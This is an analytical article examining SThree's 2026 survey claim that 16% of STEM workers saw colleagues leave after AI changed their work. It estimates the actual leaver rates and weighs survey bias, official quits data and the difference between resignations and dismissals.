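# SThree's 2026 survey on STEM workers leaving jobs changed by AI

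## What the survey asked and what it found

In the summer of 2026, YouGov surveyed 4,126 people working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, the US and Japan for SThree, a British STEM recruitment firm. SThree published a few of the results on 20 October in a press release, *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"* (2026). Its headline finding was that 16% of respondents reported that colleagues had left in the past year after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". SThree concluded that AI is changing some technical jobs so much that people choose to leave them. News outlets in English, German and Arabic reported the story.

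SThree is listed on the London Stock Exchange and calls itself a "global STEM workforce consultancy" in its *FY26 Q1 Trading Update* (2026). It finds engineers, life scientists and technologists for around 6,000 client companies, some as permanent staff and many more on contract, so its business depends on people changing jobs. The five countries in the survey are also its five largest markets, though SThree says it chose them because they account for about half of the world's research spending and international patent filings. The small print under that claim still refers to an estimate for the United Arab Emirates, which was in the 2025 survey but not this one. Describing the five as "the world's largest and most influential STEM economies" is generous, because the survey leaves out China, one of the two biggest spenders on research.

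### The five-country figures

YouGov ran the survey online between 10 July and 1 September 2026. SThree describes the respondents as "STEM employees" but does not explain how YouGov decided who qualified. The category may be very wide, extending well beyond research chemists and software engineers. For an earlier study, SThree put the number of STEM workers in Britain at 9.4 million, according to TechRadar's *STEM workers are wasting productivity due to lack of good AI tools*. That is more than a quarter of everyone in work there. IT Brief UK's *UK faces mounting STEM talent exodus amid tighter visa rules* (2025), which covered the previous year's survey, included healthcare and manufacturing in its list of STEM sectors.

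SThree released six percentages for the five countries combined. The head counts below are simple multiplications of the rounded percentages.

| Share | Roughly how many people | What they reported, in SThree's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 660 | They "have seen STEM colleagues leave after AI changed their work 'beyond recognition'" |
| 14% | 580 | They "saw colleagues leave for AI-related reasons linked to reduced career progression" |
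| 13% | 540 | They "cited unsustainable workloads" |
| 45% | 1,860 | Their "organisation has struggled to replace specialists who left in the past year" |
| 37% | 1,530 | Their employer is bringing in technology such as AI "too quickly to fully consider the impact on people's roles" |
| 32% | 1,320 | "Senior employees are doing work previously done by junior colleagues", which SThree links to AI reshaping entry-level roles |

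The first three figures are all witness shares. A witness share is the percentage of respondents who say they saw at least one colleague leave for a given reason. A departure counts as AI-related if the respondent attributes it to AI, whatever the leaver's own reason was. The 16% is therefore the percentage of respondents who noticed a colleague leaving. SThree did not publish the percentage of STEM workers who actually left. The wording of the 13% is ambiguous, because people who "cited" heavy workloads could have meant their own. But SThree put it in the same sentence as the 14%, and the German results list the same three reasons in the same order, so it is almost certainly a witness share too.

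The 45% figure concerns specialists who left in the past year, apparently for any reason, not just AI. SThree printed it directly under the 16% at the top of the release, so a hurried reader will connect the two and conclude that employers cannot replace the people AI drove out. The 37% figure reflects an opinion about pace, and the 32% concerns who does which work.

Adding 16%, 14% and 13% to conclude that 43% saw an AI-related departure would also be a mistake, because the same respondent can count under two or all three of the reasons. SThree did not report the share of respondents across all five countries who saw any AI-related departure, though that would be the natural headline for a survey like this.

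Timo Lehne, SThree's chief executive, read the results as a warning about keeping staff. Lehne said that if experienced people no longer find the work or the progression they signed up for, "they can take their expertise elsewhere", leaving a gap that is costly to fill. Lehne added that more movement also gives companies a chance to hire specialists who used to be out of reach. These comments are rather careful, and the bolder claims, that scientists and engineers are "voting with their feet" and "choosing to leave themselves", appear in the unsigned text around the quotations. No figure in the release separates resignations from dismissals.

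### What SThree has not published

The file attached to the release and labelled "SThree 2026 STEM Workforce Report" is an image of a cover. By early December 2026, no full report, questionnaire, explanation of YouGov's weighting or set of tables by country had appeared publicly. SThree published more the year before, including country editions such as its *Netherlands STEM Workforce Report*, which had a chapter on replacing staff and a page about the research.

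The lack of a questionnaire matters most. "Beyond recognition" is a strong phrase, so it makes a difference whether respondents came up with it or ticked it on a list. They very probably ticked it, because the German coverage gives a percentage for the exact equivalent, "bis zur Unkenntlichkeit", and hundreds of people would not independently choose the same idiom in two languages. We don't know what else was on the list, including whether it offered dismissal or replacement by AI as a reason for a colleague's departure, or whether respondents could say they had no idea why someone left.

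Sampling error is a small concern by comparison. A random sample of 4,126 people would give the 16% a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. But YouGov's online surveys use people who have signed up to answer questions, so that margin is only a guide.

### The German results

Four days after the release, the German news agency dpa ran a story with figures for Germany alone, which the Ostfriesen-Zeitung carried in *Wandel im Berufsalltag* (roughly, "change in everyday working life"). The German sample was 817 people in STEM jobs (MINT in German). Of these, 38.4% (314 people) reported that colleagues from their team had left the company for AI-related reasons in the previous twelve months.

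dpa then gives the reasons as shares of "those affected", which only makes sense if it means the 314 witnesses:

- 52.2% named work that had changed beyond recognition
- 46.5% named a lack of prospects for development
- 36.9% named a workload that was no longer bearable

Changed work was the reason respondents gave most often, but that does not necessarily make it the "Hauptgrund" (main reason), as the news agency dpa calls it. The three shares add up to 135.6%, so respondents could name several reasons, and some may have had several departures in mind. YouGov surveyed people about their colleagues, and none of the published results come from the colleagues who left. dpa nevertheless writes as though they did, reporting that nearly half of "those affected" complained about their prospects.

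The German and five-country figures have different bases, so they need converting before they can be compared. In Germany, 38.4% of respondents saw an AI-related departure, and 52.2% of those named changed work as a reason, which is 20% of all German respondents. The same calculation gives 18% for lack of prospects and 14% for workload. The figures for the five countries together are 16%, 14% and 13%, so Germany is a little above average on all three. The three German figures add up to 52% of respondents, but only 38.4% saw any AI-related departure, so the reasons overlap. If they overlapped to the same degree everywhere, about 32% of the full sample saw at least one such departure. That estimate relies on a single country's pattern, and SThree has published nothing to check it against.

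In the life sciences, which dpa takes to include medicine, 56.8% of respondents reported AI-related departures from their team, compared with 28.9% in IT and 29.6% in engineering. The dpa report does not explain why IT had the lowest share of the three, even though AI tools have spread fastest in software.

The plain average of these three numbers is 38.4%, exactly the German total, as it would be if YouGov had questioned about equal numbers of people from each field and left the answers unweighted. For example, samples of 273, 270 and 274 people, with 155, 78 and 81 witnesses among them, reproduce all four percentages to the decimal. Other splits would also fit, so this is only an inference. But if it is right, the German total depends heavily on how many life scientists YouGov included. Weighting the total to match the German STEM workforce would lower it to about 32% if people in life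 sciences and medicine made up a tenth of that workforce, and raise it to 43% if they made up half.

The five-country figure of 16% may differ a good deal from the share among all STEM workers in those countries. The German sample is almost exactly a fifth of the whole, which suggests that all five countries had equal samples. If so, and unless YouGov weighted the results afterwards, the 16% is an average of the five countries. A Dutch respondent would then count as much as an American one, though the US has many times more STEM workers than the Netherlands.

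### SThree's earlier surveys

This was at least the fourth survey of STEM workers that SThree had commissioned in four years, and the subject changed each time. The 2023 survey was about fear of being replaced. *Half of UK Tech workers fear losing their job to AI* (2023), a release from SThree's subsidiary Computer Futures, reported that 52% of UK technology professionals worried about losing their job to AI and automation.

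The next survey, *How the STEM world works*, was out by November 2024, when SThree cited it in its *STEM skills shortages* (2024). Its respondents had nearly the opposite complaint to those in 2026. SThree surveyed more than 2,500 people in the same five countries and reported that they were losing an average of six hours a week because they lacked advanced AI tools. According to The Global Recruiter's *$773 billion 'productivity gap' in STEM*, SThree valued the lost time at $773 billion a year across 59 million workers. Almost half of the respondents (49%) rated their company's adoption of AI as poor compared with its peers, and 57% called their leaders "digitally illiterate". In 2026, 37% think their employer is moving too fast. SThree reported answers to different questions in the two surveys, so the results don't show a change of opinion. Both findings can be true of the same company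 if it delays for two years and then adopts AI in a rush.

The new survey belongs to the STEM Workforce Report, a series SThree launched in 2025. The 2025 survey focused on cross-border poaching. YouGov did the fieldwork that July and August, with 5,391 respondents in the five countries plus the United Arab Emirates. Yanatma reported in *Tech workers poached by rival countries as race for talent intensifies* that 35% had heard from a rival company about a job overseas in the past year, and 19% were planning a move abroad or already making one. Of that 19%, 57% had accepted a new role. SThree multiplied the two percentages and announced that up to 11% of STEM workers worldwide might relocate in the coming year, but a survey of six countries is limited support for a worldwide estimate.

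In 2025, Yanatma reported that 39% of STEM leaders in Germany had seen talent leave for other countries in the previous year. In the 2026 survey, 38.4% of German STEM professionals had seen colleagues leave over AI. The groups are different, and some departures could count as both kinds. Still, it looks as if a large minority will report whichever kind of departure they are asked about, which is a reason to be wary of treating either figure as a measure of one cause.

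### The headlines

On 23 October, the technology site TechRadar ran an article whose headline referred to "a growing number" of people in science and technology whose co-workers had left because of what AI had done to their jobs (Hale, 2026). SThree's published data cannot show whether the number is growing, because they cover only one point in time. The release gives no earlier figure for AI-related departures, and neither do the published results of the 2025 survey, which focus on moves abroad.

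The question about replacing people is the closest to one asked in both years, and the share reporting difficulty fell from 49% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Even these figures may not be comparable, because sources differ on what the 49% measured. The Global Recruiter's *STEM Workforce Report launches* describes it as the share of employers who struggled to replace "departed colleagues" in general, while Williams (2025), in *More than a third of STEM professionals consider moving abroad*, wrote that it concerned staff who had relocated abroad. The 2025 figure also included Emirati respondents, and the 2026 figure did not. The two figures are therefore not a sound basis for inferring a trend in either direction.

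Hale's article also included the line "Skilled professionals are fed up with AI". SThree released no figure on that, and when YouGov asked the German respondents about their feelings, they chose favourable words far more often than unfavourable ones. TechRadar had reported the earlier survey as showing that STEM workers were not getting the AI they needed.

The German headline, which Rhein-Zeitung's *Wandel im Berufsalltag* (2026) also ran, was "KI wird zum Kündigungsgrund". It is hard to translate because a "Kündigungsgrund" can be either a reason to quit or grounds for firing someone. The body of the dpa story suggests the first meaning, since it describes workers changing jobs. In the headline of Sky News Arabia's *وسط تغير بيئة العمل.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يصبح سببا للاستقالة في ألمانيا*, AI becomes a reason in Germany for "istiqala", which means only resignation.

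## How many departures lie behind "one in six"

In a hypothetical company, 120 engineers work in six teams of 20. During the year, one engineer leaves because AI has changed the job. The other 19 people in that team all notice, so if YouGov surveyed the 119 engineers who stayed, 16% would report that a colleague had left, the same witness share as in SThree's headline. But the company's leaver rate, the percentage of workers who left for that reason during the year, would be only 0.8%.

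We can still use basic probability to estimate the leaver rate from the 16% if we assume how many colleagues each respondent can observe.

### From witness share to leaver rate

Suppose that each respondent can observe n colleagues, and that each of those colleagues has the same probability q of leaving for this reason within the year, whatever the others do. The chance that one particular colleague does not leave is 1 − q, and the chance that none of the n leaves is (1 − q)ⁿ. In every other case the respondent sees at least one departure. The witness share W is therefore:

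W = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Solving for the leaver rate gives q = 1 − (1 − W)^(1/n). The table applies this formula to the 16% and to the 38.4% of German respondents who saw a colleague leave for any AI-related reason.

| Colleagues each respondent can observe | Leaver rate if 16% saw a departure | Leaver rate if 38.4% saw one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 0.35% | 1.0% |

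The 16% could mean that as many as 34 in every 1,000 STEM professionals left because of transformed work, or as few as three or four in every 1,000. SThree refers only to "colleagues", which could mean the people at nearby desks or everyone in the building. The German story in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung is a little more specific, saying that colleagues left "aus ihrem Team" (from their team). That points towards the upper rows of the table, but a team could have four members or forty.

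SThree's wording is also plural ("seen colleagues leave"), so it is unclear whether one departure was enough for a yes, though most people would probably say yes after seeing one. If respondents counted only two or more departures, the leaver rate with 20 colleagues would be about 3.6% instead of 0.9%. Recent recruits also had less time to see anyone leave (only a few months for someone who joined a team in May), so the yearly rate behind the 16% must be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

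### Clustered departures

The weakest assumption is that colleagues leave independently of each other. An employer may introduce an AI tool across a whole department at once, and people whose closest colleagues have left may leave too.

Suppose 1% of STEM professionals leave in a year and everyone has 20 colleagues. If the departures are spread evenly across teams, about 18% of people see at least one. If they all come from one team in twenty instead, each of those teams loses a fifth of its members. Nobody in the other teams sees a departure, so only about 5% of people see one, although just as many people have left.

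When departures cluster, more people must therefore leave to produce the same share of witnesses. If the affected teams each lost a fifth of their members, about 3.2% of the workforce would have to leave to produce SThree's 16%, compared with 0.9% if people left independently. So for a given n, the formula gives a minimum for q. Departures could in theory be spaced more evenly than chance would produce, with at most one per team, but this would lower the minimum for 20 colleagues only from 0.9% to 0.8%.

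If everyone has the same number of colleagues, the leaver rate also has a maximum of 16%, which it could reach only if every witness had lost every colleague. The rate equals the witness share multiplied by the average proportion of their colleagues that witnesses lost, so it was 1.6% if they lost a tenth on average and 4% if they lost a quarter. Both limits depend on accurate answers. The true rate would be higher if respondents missed departures and lower if they reported some mistakenly.

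### Germany and the other reasons for leaving

About 20% of the German respondents (52.2% of the 38.4%) saw someone leave over changed work, and this figure, rather than the 38.4%, is comparable to the 16% for all five countries. If each respondent has ten colleagues, it implies a leaver rate of at least 2.2%, against 1.7% for the five countries together. The 16% includes the Germans, so the share in the other four countries must average about 15%, unless YouGov weighted the results.

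If respondents everywhere could name several reasons, as they could in Germany, then between 16% and 43% across the five countries named at least one of changed work, progression and workload. The share would be 16% if everyone who named progression or workload also named changed work, and 43% if nobody named more than one of the three. The overlap in the German answers suggests 32%. Using that share and assuming ten colleagues per respondent, the formula gives at least 3.8% of STEM professionals leaving for one or more of these reasons.

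Team size could also help explain why 56.8% of German respondents in life sciences saw an AI-related departure, almost double the 28.9% in IT. If people in both fields left at the same rate of 3.3% a year, an IT specialist with 10 colleagues would have a 29% chance of seeing someone leave, and a life scientist with 25 colleagues would have a 57% chance. The life sciences figure includes medicine, and hospital departments can be large. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has published the respondents' team sizes, but the gap between the two fields is poor evidence that life scientists are twice as likely to leave.

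### Counting leavers through their colleagues

Researchers who study hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs, also often have to estimate a group's size from what other people know about it. One way to do this is the network scale-up method. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) traces it to Mexico City after the 1985 earthquake, when a researcher asked people how many of the dead they had known.

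The method assumes that a group makes up the same share of people's acquaintances as it does of the population. Researchers count respondents' connections to members of the group and divide by respondents' total connections. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014) gives an example in which respondents have 5,000 connections to people who inject drugs and 100,000 connections in all, so the estimate is that 5% of the population injects drugs.

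The earliest version of the method used yes-or-no answers, like the formula above. It started from the probability that a respondent knows nobody in the group, which is (1 − q)ᵐ for someone who knows m people, and averaged this over networks of different sizes. Later versions used counts, which contain much more information, because someone who has seen six colleagues leave gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question as someone who has seen one.

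YouGov would have needed two numbers from each respondent:

- how many colleagues they had in their team a year ago
- how many of those colleagues have since left because AI changed their work

If the 4,126 respondents had an average of 20 colleagues each, their answers would cover about 82,500 people, and 825 departures would mean a leaver rate of 1%. Departures concentrated in a few teams would not bias this estimate, because a team that lost four people would count as four departures. Multiple reports of the same leaver would not bias it either, because 19 people can report on each colleague, whether that colleague left or stayed.

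The method would be easier to use at work than in most of its usual settings, because most people can count their team. Few people can say how many people they know in total, so researchers usually estimate that number by asking how many they know from groups of known size, such as doctors or widowers.

Counts have their own errors, and Laga and colleagues describe three that would matter here. "Barrier effects" arise because some respondents are more likely than others to know members of the group. One estimate of HIV prevalence in the US was unusually high because the researchers had interviewed only Florida residents, and a sample with too many people from badly affected STEM fields would also produce too high an estimate. "Transmission error" happens when respondents don't know that an acquaintance belongs to the group. In one study, HIV-positive people reported that only 49% of their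 relatives knew of their status. People who resign may also keep their reasons to themselves, and a writer who had surveyed workers cautioned in Fortune (2026) that it is hard for people to be sure whether AI caused changes even in their own jobs. "Recall error" tends to make people overcount small groups and undercount large ones. People who left because of AI are probably a small group, so respondents may overcount them. Biases like these led the World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme to class the method as still "under development" in 2010.

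Feehan and Salganik proposed a way to deal with some of this. The number of reports people make about a group must equal the number its members receive, so the size of the group is the total number of reports divided by the average number per member. If a workforce of 1,000 made 200 reports of AI-related departures, and each leaver had on average 10 colleagues who would report them, there would be 20 leavers. To find that average, researchers would also have to survey the leavers and ask how many of their former colleagues know why they left. SThree is in an unusually good position to do this because it finds jobs for people who change employers.

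The correction works even if many colleagues never learn why someone left, but it fails if respondents report people who do not belong in the group, such as someone who left for better pay and whose colleagues wrongly blamed AI. Feehan and Salganik warn that such false reports push the estimate up.

### Sampling error and online panels

For a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points on the 16% and 3.3 on the German 38.4%, which comes from far fewer people. With 20 colleagues per respondent, an error of 1.1 points would keep the estimated leaver rate between 0.8% and 0.9%, so sampling error matters far less than not knowing the size of the teams.

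But the margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for any differences between people who join YouGov's online panel and people who don't. Surveying more members of the same panel does not remove those differences.

Researchers can measure the problem by asking panel members questions whose answers are already known from official data. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) did this for US adults, using 28 benchmarks on subjects such as work, health and voting. Three samples came from opt-in sources, where people volunteer or respond to advertisements, and three from panels recruited at random. The opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for the random panels. Each sample had a target of 5,000 people, according to Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. A truly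 random sample of that size should rarely be wrong by more than 1.4 points.

Some of the largest errors concerned work. The opt-in samples underestimated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points, and overestimated the share who had received unemployment compensation by 10. If SThree's headline figure were off by up to 5.8 points, the true share of witnesses would be between about 10% and 22%. If each respondent had 20 colleagues, those two shares would imply leaver rates of 0.5% and 1.2%. The Pew average comes from general questions to American adults, so it is only a rough guide to a survey of STEM professionals in five countries.

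People who answer carelessly or dishonestly are especially likely to distort a survey result when the true answer is usually no. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 American opt-in respondents questions to which virtually nobody could truthfully answer yes. Ten per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist. At least one of four such questions got a yes from 18% of respondents. Separately, 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences.

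Respondents like these would inflate a witness share. If 7% of SThree's sample said yes to everything, only about 10% of the remaining respondents would have reported a departure over transformed work, and the minimum leaver rate with 20 colleagues would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%. A survey of STEM professionals might attract such respondents, since Mercer notes that bogus respondents may say yes to qualify for surveys of specific groups. People who claimed to be college graduates also failed the trap questions 11 percentage points more often than those who claimed only some college education.

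Mercer's respondents came from Cint's Lucid Marketplace through CloudResearch, according to Pew Research Center. YouGov runs its own panel and may well do better. It reported in *Pew Research* that it had beaten its competitors on accuracy in an earlier Pew test.

YouGov has had serious trouble with fraudulent respondents. Its 2024 survey for the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, found that 12% of people went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, and the charity announced a "quiet revival". But NatCen's *No revival in sight* found that weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025 in the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random. YouGov later re-examined its data and found enough fraudulent respondents to change the key result by "a few points". The Bible Society retracted its study on 26 March 2026, as Pew Research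 Center noted.

YouGov said that fraud does more damage in surveys of hard-to-reach groups, because fewer genuine respondents are available and fraudsters go where they expect more surveys and rewards. STEM professionals may be such a group, particularly in specialised fields. YouGov has since tightened its checks and says that under 1% of its UK panellists now fail them. That figure covers only the UK, and most of SThree's respondents were probably in the other four countries. If the failure rate were as low across SThree's whole sample, and the checks caught nearly all fraudsters, fraud would barely affect the 16%.

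## Whether people are leaving by choice

SThree presented the departures as voluntary and contrasted them with AI "simply replacing workers". But a respondent who had "seen colleagues leave" could have been thinking of people who resigned, accepted a redundancy payment or were fired.

The best evidence for SThree's reading that people are leaving by choice is the other reasons respondents could give. Poor career prospects and an unbearable workload are reasons to resign, not grounds for dismissal, so respondents who named them probably had resignations in mind. "After AI changed their work" is more ambiguous, because it could describe an engineer who disliked the new job or one who was no longer needed for it. If YouGov's list had no option for dismissal, respondents whose colleagues had lost their jobs to AI may have picked the closest available answer.

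### Resignation, dismissal and the cases in between

A worker who resigns chooses to leave a job they could have kept, while in a dismissal the employer ends the job regardless of what the worker wants. Dismissal includes redundancy and layoffs as well as firing for misconduct or poor work. Many departures are harder to classify as one or the other.

An employer that wants to cut posts may offer **voluntary redundancy**, which pays people who agree to leave. Those who accept choose to go, but they do so because the employer wants fewer people, and British law generally treats them as dismissed. Voluntary redundancy could matter a good deal in Germany and Japan, where dismissing permanent staff is difficult and large companies often shrink through such offers. If AI is the reason for the cuts, these volunteers are an example of AI replacing workers, which SThree says is not the main story.

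A contractor may leave at the end of a contract because they turned down an extension or because they were never offered one. Only those who turned one down chose to leave, and colleagues may not know which happened. As a supplier of contractors, SThree should be alert to this difference.

A 61-year-old chemist who retires early rather than learn a new way of working is usually leaving by choice, unless the employer pressed for it. But retirement doesn't fit the warning from SThree's chief executive that experienced people can take their expertise elsewhere. US labour statistics also count retirements as "other separations", along with transfers and deaths, rather than as resignations.

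Suppose a programmer hears that AI will halve the department and resigns to take another job before the cuts. The programmer would have stayed if the job had been secure, so the threat of replacement caused the resignation. Counting it as evidence that people are leaving instead of being replaced would be misleading.

In Britain, an employee who resigns over a fundamental breach of contract can claim "constructive dismissal", where the law treats the resignation as a dismissal. An employer that turned a research chemist into a full-time checker of AI output without the chemist's agreement might risk such a claim. So when a job has literally changed "beyond recognition", it is less clear that the person who left it did so by choice.

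Britain's Labour Force Survey deals with some of these cases by asking people who recently left a job why they left. Its possible answers separate resignation from dismissal, the end of a temporary job and early retirement, but combine voluntary and compulsory redundancy. YouGov could have shown its respondents a similar list, although they would have been giving other people's reasons for leaving.

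Without such a question, the general mix of departures gives a rough starting point. About 5.1 million Americans left or lost a job in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). About 3.1 million resigned, employers laid off or fired 1.6 million, and roughly 0.4 million retired or left for other reasons. If AI-related departures had the same mix, six in ten would be resignations and SThree would be right about most of them. But the mix could easily be different, since AI can lead employers to cut jobs as well as make workers dislike them.

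### Resignations in official data

The US figures come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which employers report each month how many people they hired, lost and dismissed. The quits rate is the number of resignations in a month as a percentage of employment. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that it was 2.1% in October 2026, slightly lower than in September. Employers hired at a rate of 3.4% and laid off or fired 1% of workers, which is close to a historic low.

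The table gives quits rates for the industries most relevant to STEM, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted*. The last column is the August 2026 rate multiplied by twelve.

| Industry | August 2025 | August 2026 | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.2% | 1.1% | 13% |
| Professional and business services | 2.5% | 2.1% | 25% |
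| Manufacturing | 1.3% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Health care and social assistance | 2.2% | 2.0% | 24% |
| All industries | 2.0% | 1.9% | 23% |

Each of these rows covers workers across an industry, not just STEM professionals. "Information" includes software publishers and telecoms companies, but also film studios and newspapers. "Professional and business services" includes IT consultancies, engineering firms and research laboratories, but also cleaning companies and temp agencies, where people change jobs often. Manufacturing includes chemists at drug companies as well as the workers who pack the pills.

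In professional and business services, the monthly resignation rate fell from 3.8% in April 2022 to 2.0% in March 2026, according to Careeronaut's analysis of the same official data. Trading Economics' *US Job Quits at 2020-Lows* (2026) reports that the number of resignations across the whole economy in February 2026 was the lowest since August 2020.

The most recent changes in quits are mostly too small to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits estimated rate and level changes between August 2025 and August 2026* gives the smallest change that would be statistically significant in each industry. Without seasonal adjustment, the quit rate in the information industry fell by 0.2 percentage points over the year, but only a change of 0.6 points or more would have been significant. Resignations in manufacturing did rise significantly, by 46,000. Most of that rise came from makers of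 nondurable goods, which include food processors as well as drug and chemical companies, so it is weak evidence about scientists.

Resignations then rose by 321,000 in September, but the increase is little evidence of the exodus SThree describes. Hotels and restaurants accounted for 197,000 of it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits estimated rate and level changes between August 2026 and September 2026* (2026). Resignations in the information sector fell by about 1,000, and the rise of 31,000 in professional and business services was well within sampling error.

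The US is only one of the five countries in SThree's survey, and its workers can usually leave or lose a job at shorter notice than workers in Germany or the Netherlands. Workday, which sells personnel software, found that German employers had a two-year retention rate of 78.8%, compared with 69.6% worldwide (Kelly, 2026, *More than a third of UK workers feel "stuck" in their job*). Every European country that Workday analysed was above the worldwide average.

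If retention here means the share of all staff who are still with the employer two years later, about 11% of German staff in Workday's data leave each year for any reason. At that rate, SThree's German results are hard to believe if respondents had only a few colleagues in mind. If each of the 38.4% who saw an AI-related departure was thinking of only five colleagues, at least 9.2% of German STEM professionals would have left over AI, which is more than four-fifths of all departures at Workday's rate. With ten colleagues the share would be about two in five, and with 20 about one in five. Respondents may have had fairly large groups of colleagues in mind, or they may have blamed AI for departures with other causes. STEM professionals in SThree's sample may also change jobs much more often than the employees in Workday's data, who are probably not typical of Germany as a whole.

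### Staying in a job one would rather leave

Resignations can be low even when workers want to leave, because some doubt they can find a better job. Staying for this reason is popularly called "job hugging". Broderick (2026), in *Are you 'job hugging'?*, reported a survey of just over 1,000 US workers in which 48% said they had been doing this. Tilo (2026), in *What's behind New Zealand's 'job hugging' trend?*, reported that two in three employees in New Zealand have at some point stayed in a job despite wanting to leave.

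Workday's November 2026 findings are similar. Kelly reported that 37% of UK workers felt stuck in a role they wanted to leave, and 34% of German workers said a weak job market was keeping them in their jobs. Angelique De Vries-Schipperijn, who runs Workday's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said high retention looks like a strength "on paper" but employers should treat these answers as a warning.

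The evidence on technology workers is thinner than the headlines suggest. In October 2026, *Tech workers are 'job hugging', ISACA warns, as AI reshapes their roles* (Shepherd, 2026) covered a survey of more than 1,000 technology professionals worldwide by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT security, audit and governance. But the phrase "job hugging" came from one speaker at a press briefing, Julia Hermann of the German security firm Giesecke+Devrient, who was describing Germany. Hermann said layoffs there in industries such as carmaking had made people afraid to move, because salaries had stagnated or fallen and a new recruit would be "the first to go" in the next round of cuts.

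In ISACA's survey, 76% of respondents were satisfied with their role and 71% with their career progression. Yet 73% said they would consider changing employer within two years or had not ruled it out. That figure includes people who would merely listen to an offer, so we can infer little from it about how many will leave.

The management consultancy McKinsey has twice measured a firmer intention, that of quitting. Its *How AI is—and isn’t—changing the future of work* reports that the share of employees in their first year with an employer who intended to quit fell from 37% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, close to the 30% among employees with at least three years' service. McKinsey found no meaningful improvement in the new recruits' development or in the quality of their managers, so it attributed the fall to a tighter labour market rather than to better jobs. Both measurements predate SThree's fieldwork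 by at least six months and cover employees in general.

McKinsey also found that employees who build AI tools or use them heavily were 10 percentage points more likely than non-users to plan to quit within the next three to six months, and 7 points more likely than light users. They were also the most engaged with their work. McKinsey says they plan to quit because they know other employers want their skills. Colleagues might well describe such a departure as AI-related, and it would certainly be a choice, but it would be nearly the opposite of what SThree describes, since the person would be leaving because AI had improved their prospects.

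Workday's earlier research also suggests that a low overall rate can hide departures among the people employers most want to keep. *Stalled Career Growth Is Driving Top Talent to Quit* (2025) reported that departures of high performers rose in every industry Workday tracked, including by 64% in retail and 28% in healthcare.

### Workers who want to leave because of AI

In other surveys, many people say AI makes them want to leave. The software company Adaptavist commissioned a survey of 2,500 knowledge workers in the UK, the US, Canada, Germany and Spain, and *One in three workers eye industry exit over AI fears* (Salivio, 2026) reported the results in June. A third said AI had made them look for a way into another industry. The share was higher among younger people, at 41% of Generation Z and 37% of millennials. Among all respondents, 34% said AI had made them think about retiring early.

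Salivio's article is unclear about how strongly these workers intend to leave. It describes the same third of workers as "considering leaving their industry" in one place and "actively looking to move" in another. The second description implies that they have taken some step, perhaps applying for jobs, but people can consider leaving without doing anything about it. In the same survey, 74% said they were learning new skills to stay relevant in their current field.

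Adaptavist also overstated the findings when it repeated them. In the June figures, a third of respondents wanted to change industry, and a quarter of that group, or about 8% of all respondents, were considering fields less exposed to AI, such as manual work. In August, Adaptavist's Neal Riley put the share at "25% of workers" in a TechRadar opinion piece, *How to address the “white-collar exodus”*. He also wrote that one in three workers were "planning" to retire early, although the survey had found that they were thinking about it.

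Employees who firmly plan to quit often do not. McKinsey's figures suggest that about 30% of employees intend to quit within six months, while official data show that about 2% of US workers resign each month, or roughly 12% over six months. Even if everyone who resigned had planned to, no more than roughly two in five of those who intended to quit would have done so. The true proportion must be lower, because some people resign without having planned to, for instance after an unexpected offer. The comparison is loose, since the employees in McKinsey's figures were not necessarily American, but only a very large error would make intentions a good guide to departures.

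Adaptavist's finding that a third of knowledge workers say AI makes them want to change industry is even further from what people do. In the US information industry, resignations for all reasons equal about 13% of staff a year, and many of those who resign will take a similar job at a rival, so most of the workers who say they want to change industry cannot be doing so within a year.

Workers who have stayed may still leave later. In October, Stoller's *The job market is brutal* (2026) reported that nearly one in three workers wanted to quit despite the weak market. Dunham's *Job hugging has an expiration date, and 2027 could be it* (2026) raised the possibility that a recovery in hiring could lead dissatisfied workers to look elsewhere. Job openings show early signs of a recovery in fields that AI might seem likely to shrink. Irwin reported that US openings in October rose by 162,000 in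 finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, but the hiring rate did not change. In early November, *Quits ticked up, but economists say it's still a terrible time* (2026), a report by the US radio programme Marketplace, put hiring at about its level in 2012 and 2013.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Some people who lose their jobs to AI have no choice. In November, Martins (2026) reported in *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* that businesses admit to using AI to help cut headcount. Riley cites cuts of thousands of jobs at Microsoft and Meta, and of 200 entry-level roles at the accounting firm PwC, as reasons for workers' anxiety.

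Such cases are difficult to turn into a reliable total for 2026. JOLTS counts layoffs but does not record why employers made them. Counts based on company announcements depend on what employers choose to say. They include planned cuts that may never happen and miss employers that quietly let contracts expire.

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Investors may see job cuts attributed to AI as progress, whereas cuts blamed on falling sales are bad news. A company may also lay people off to pay for its spending on AI, and those people lose their jobs because of AI even though no software can do their work. But an employer that wants staff to cooperate with new tools has a reason to keep quiet about jobs those tools have replaced. A total based on employers' statements could therefore be too high or too low.

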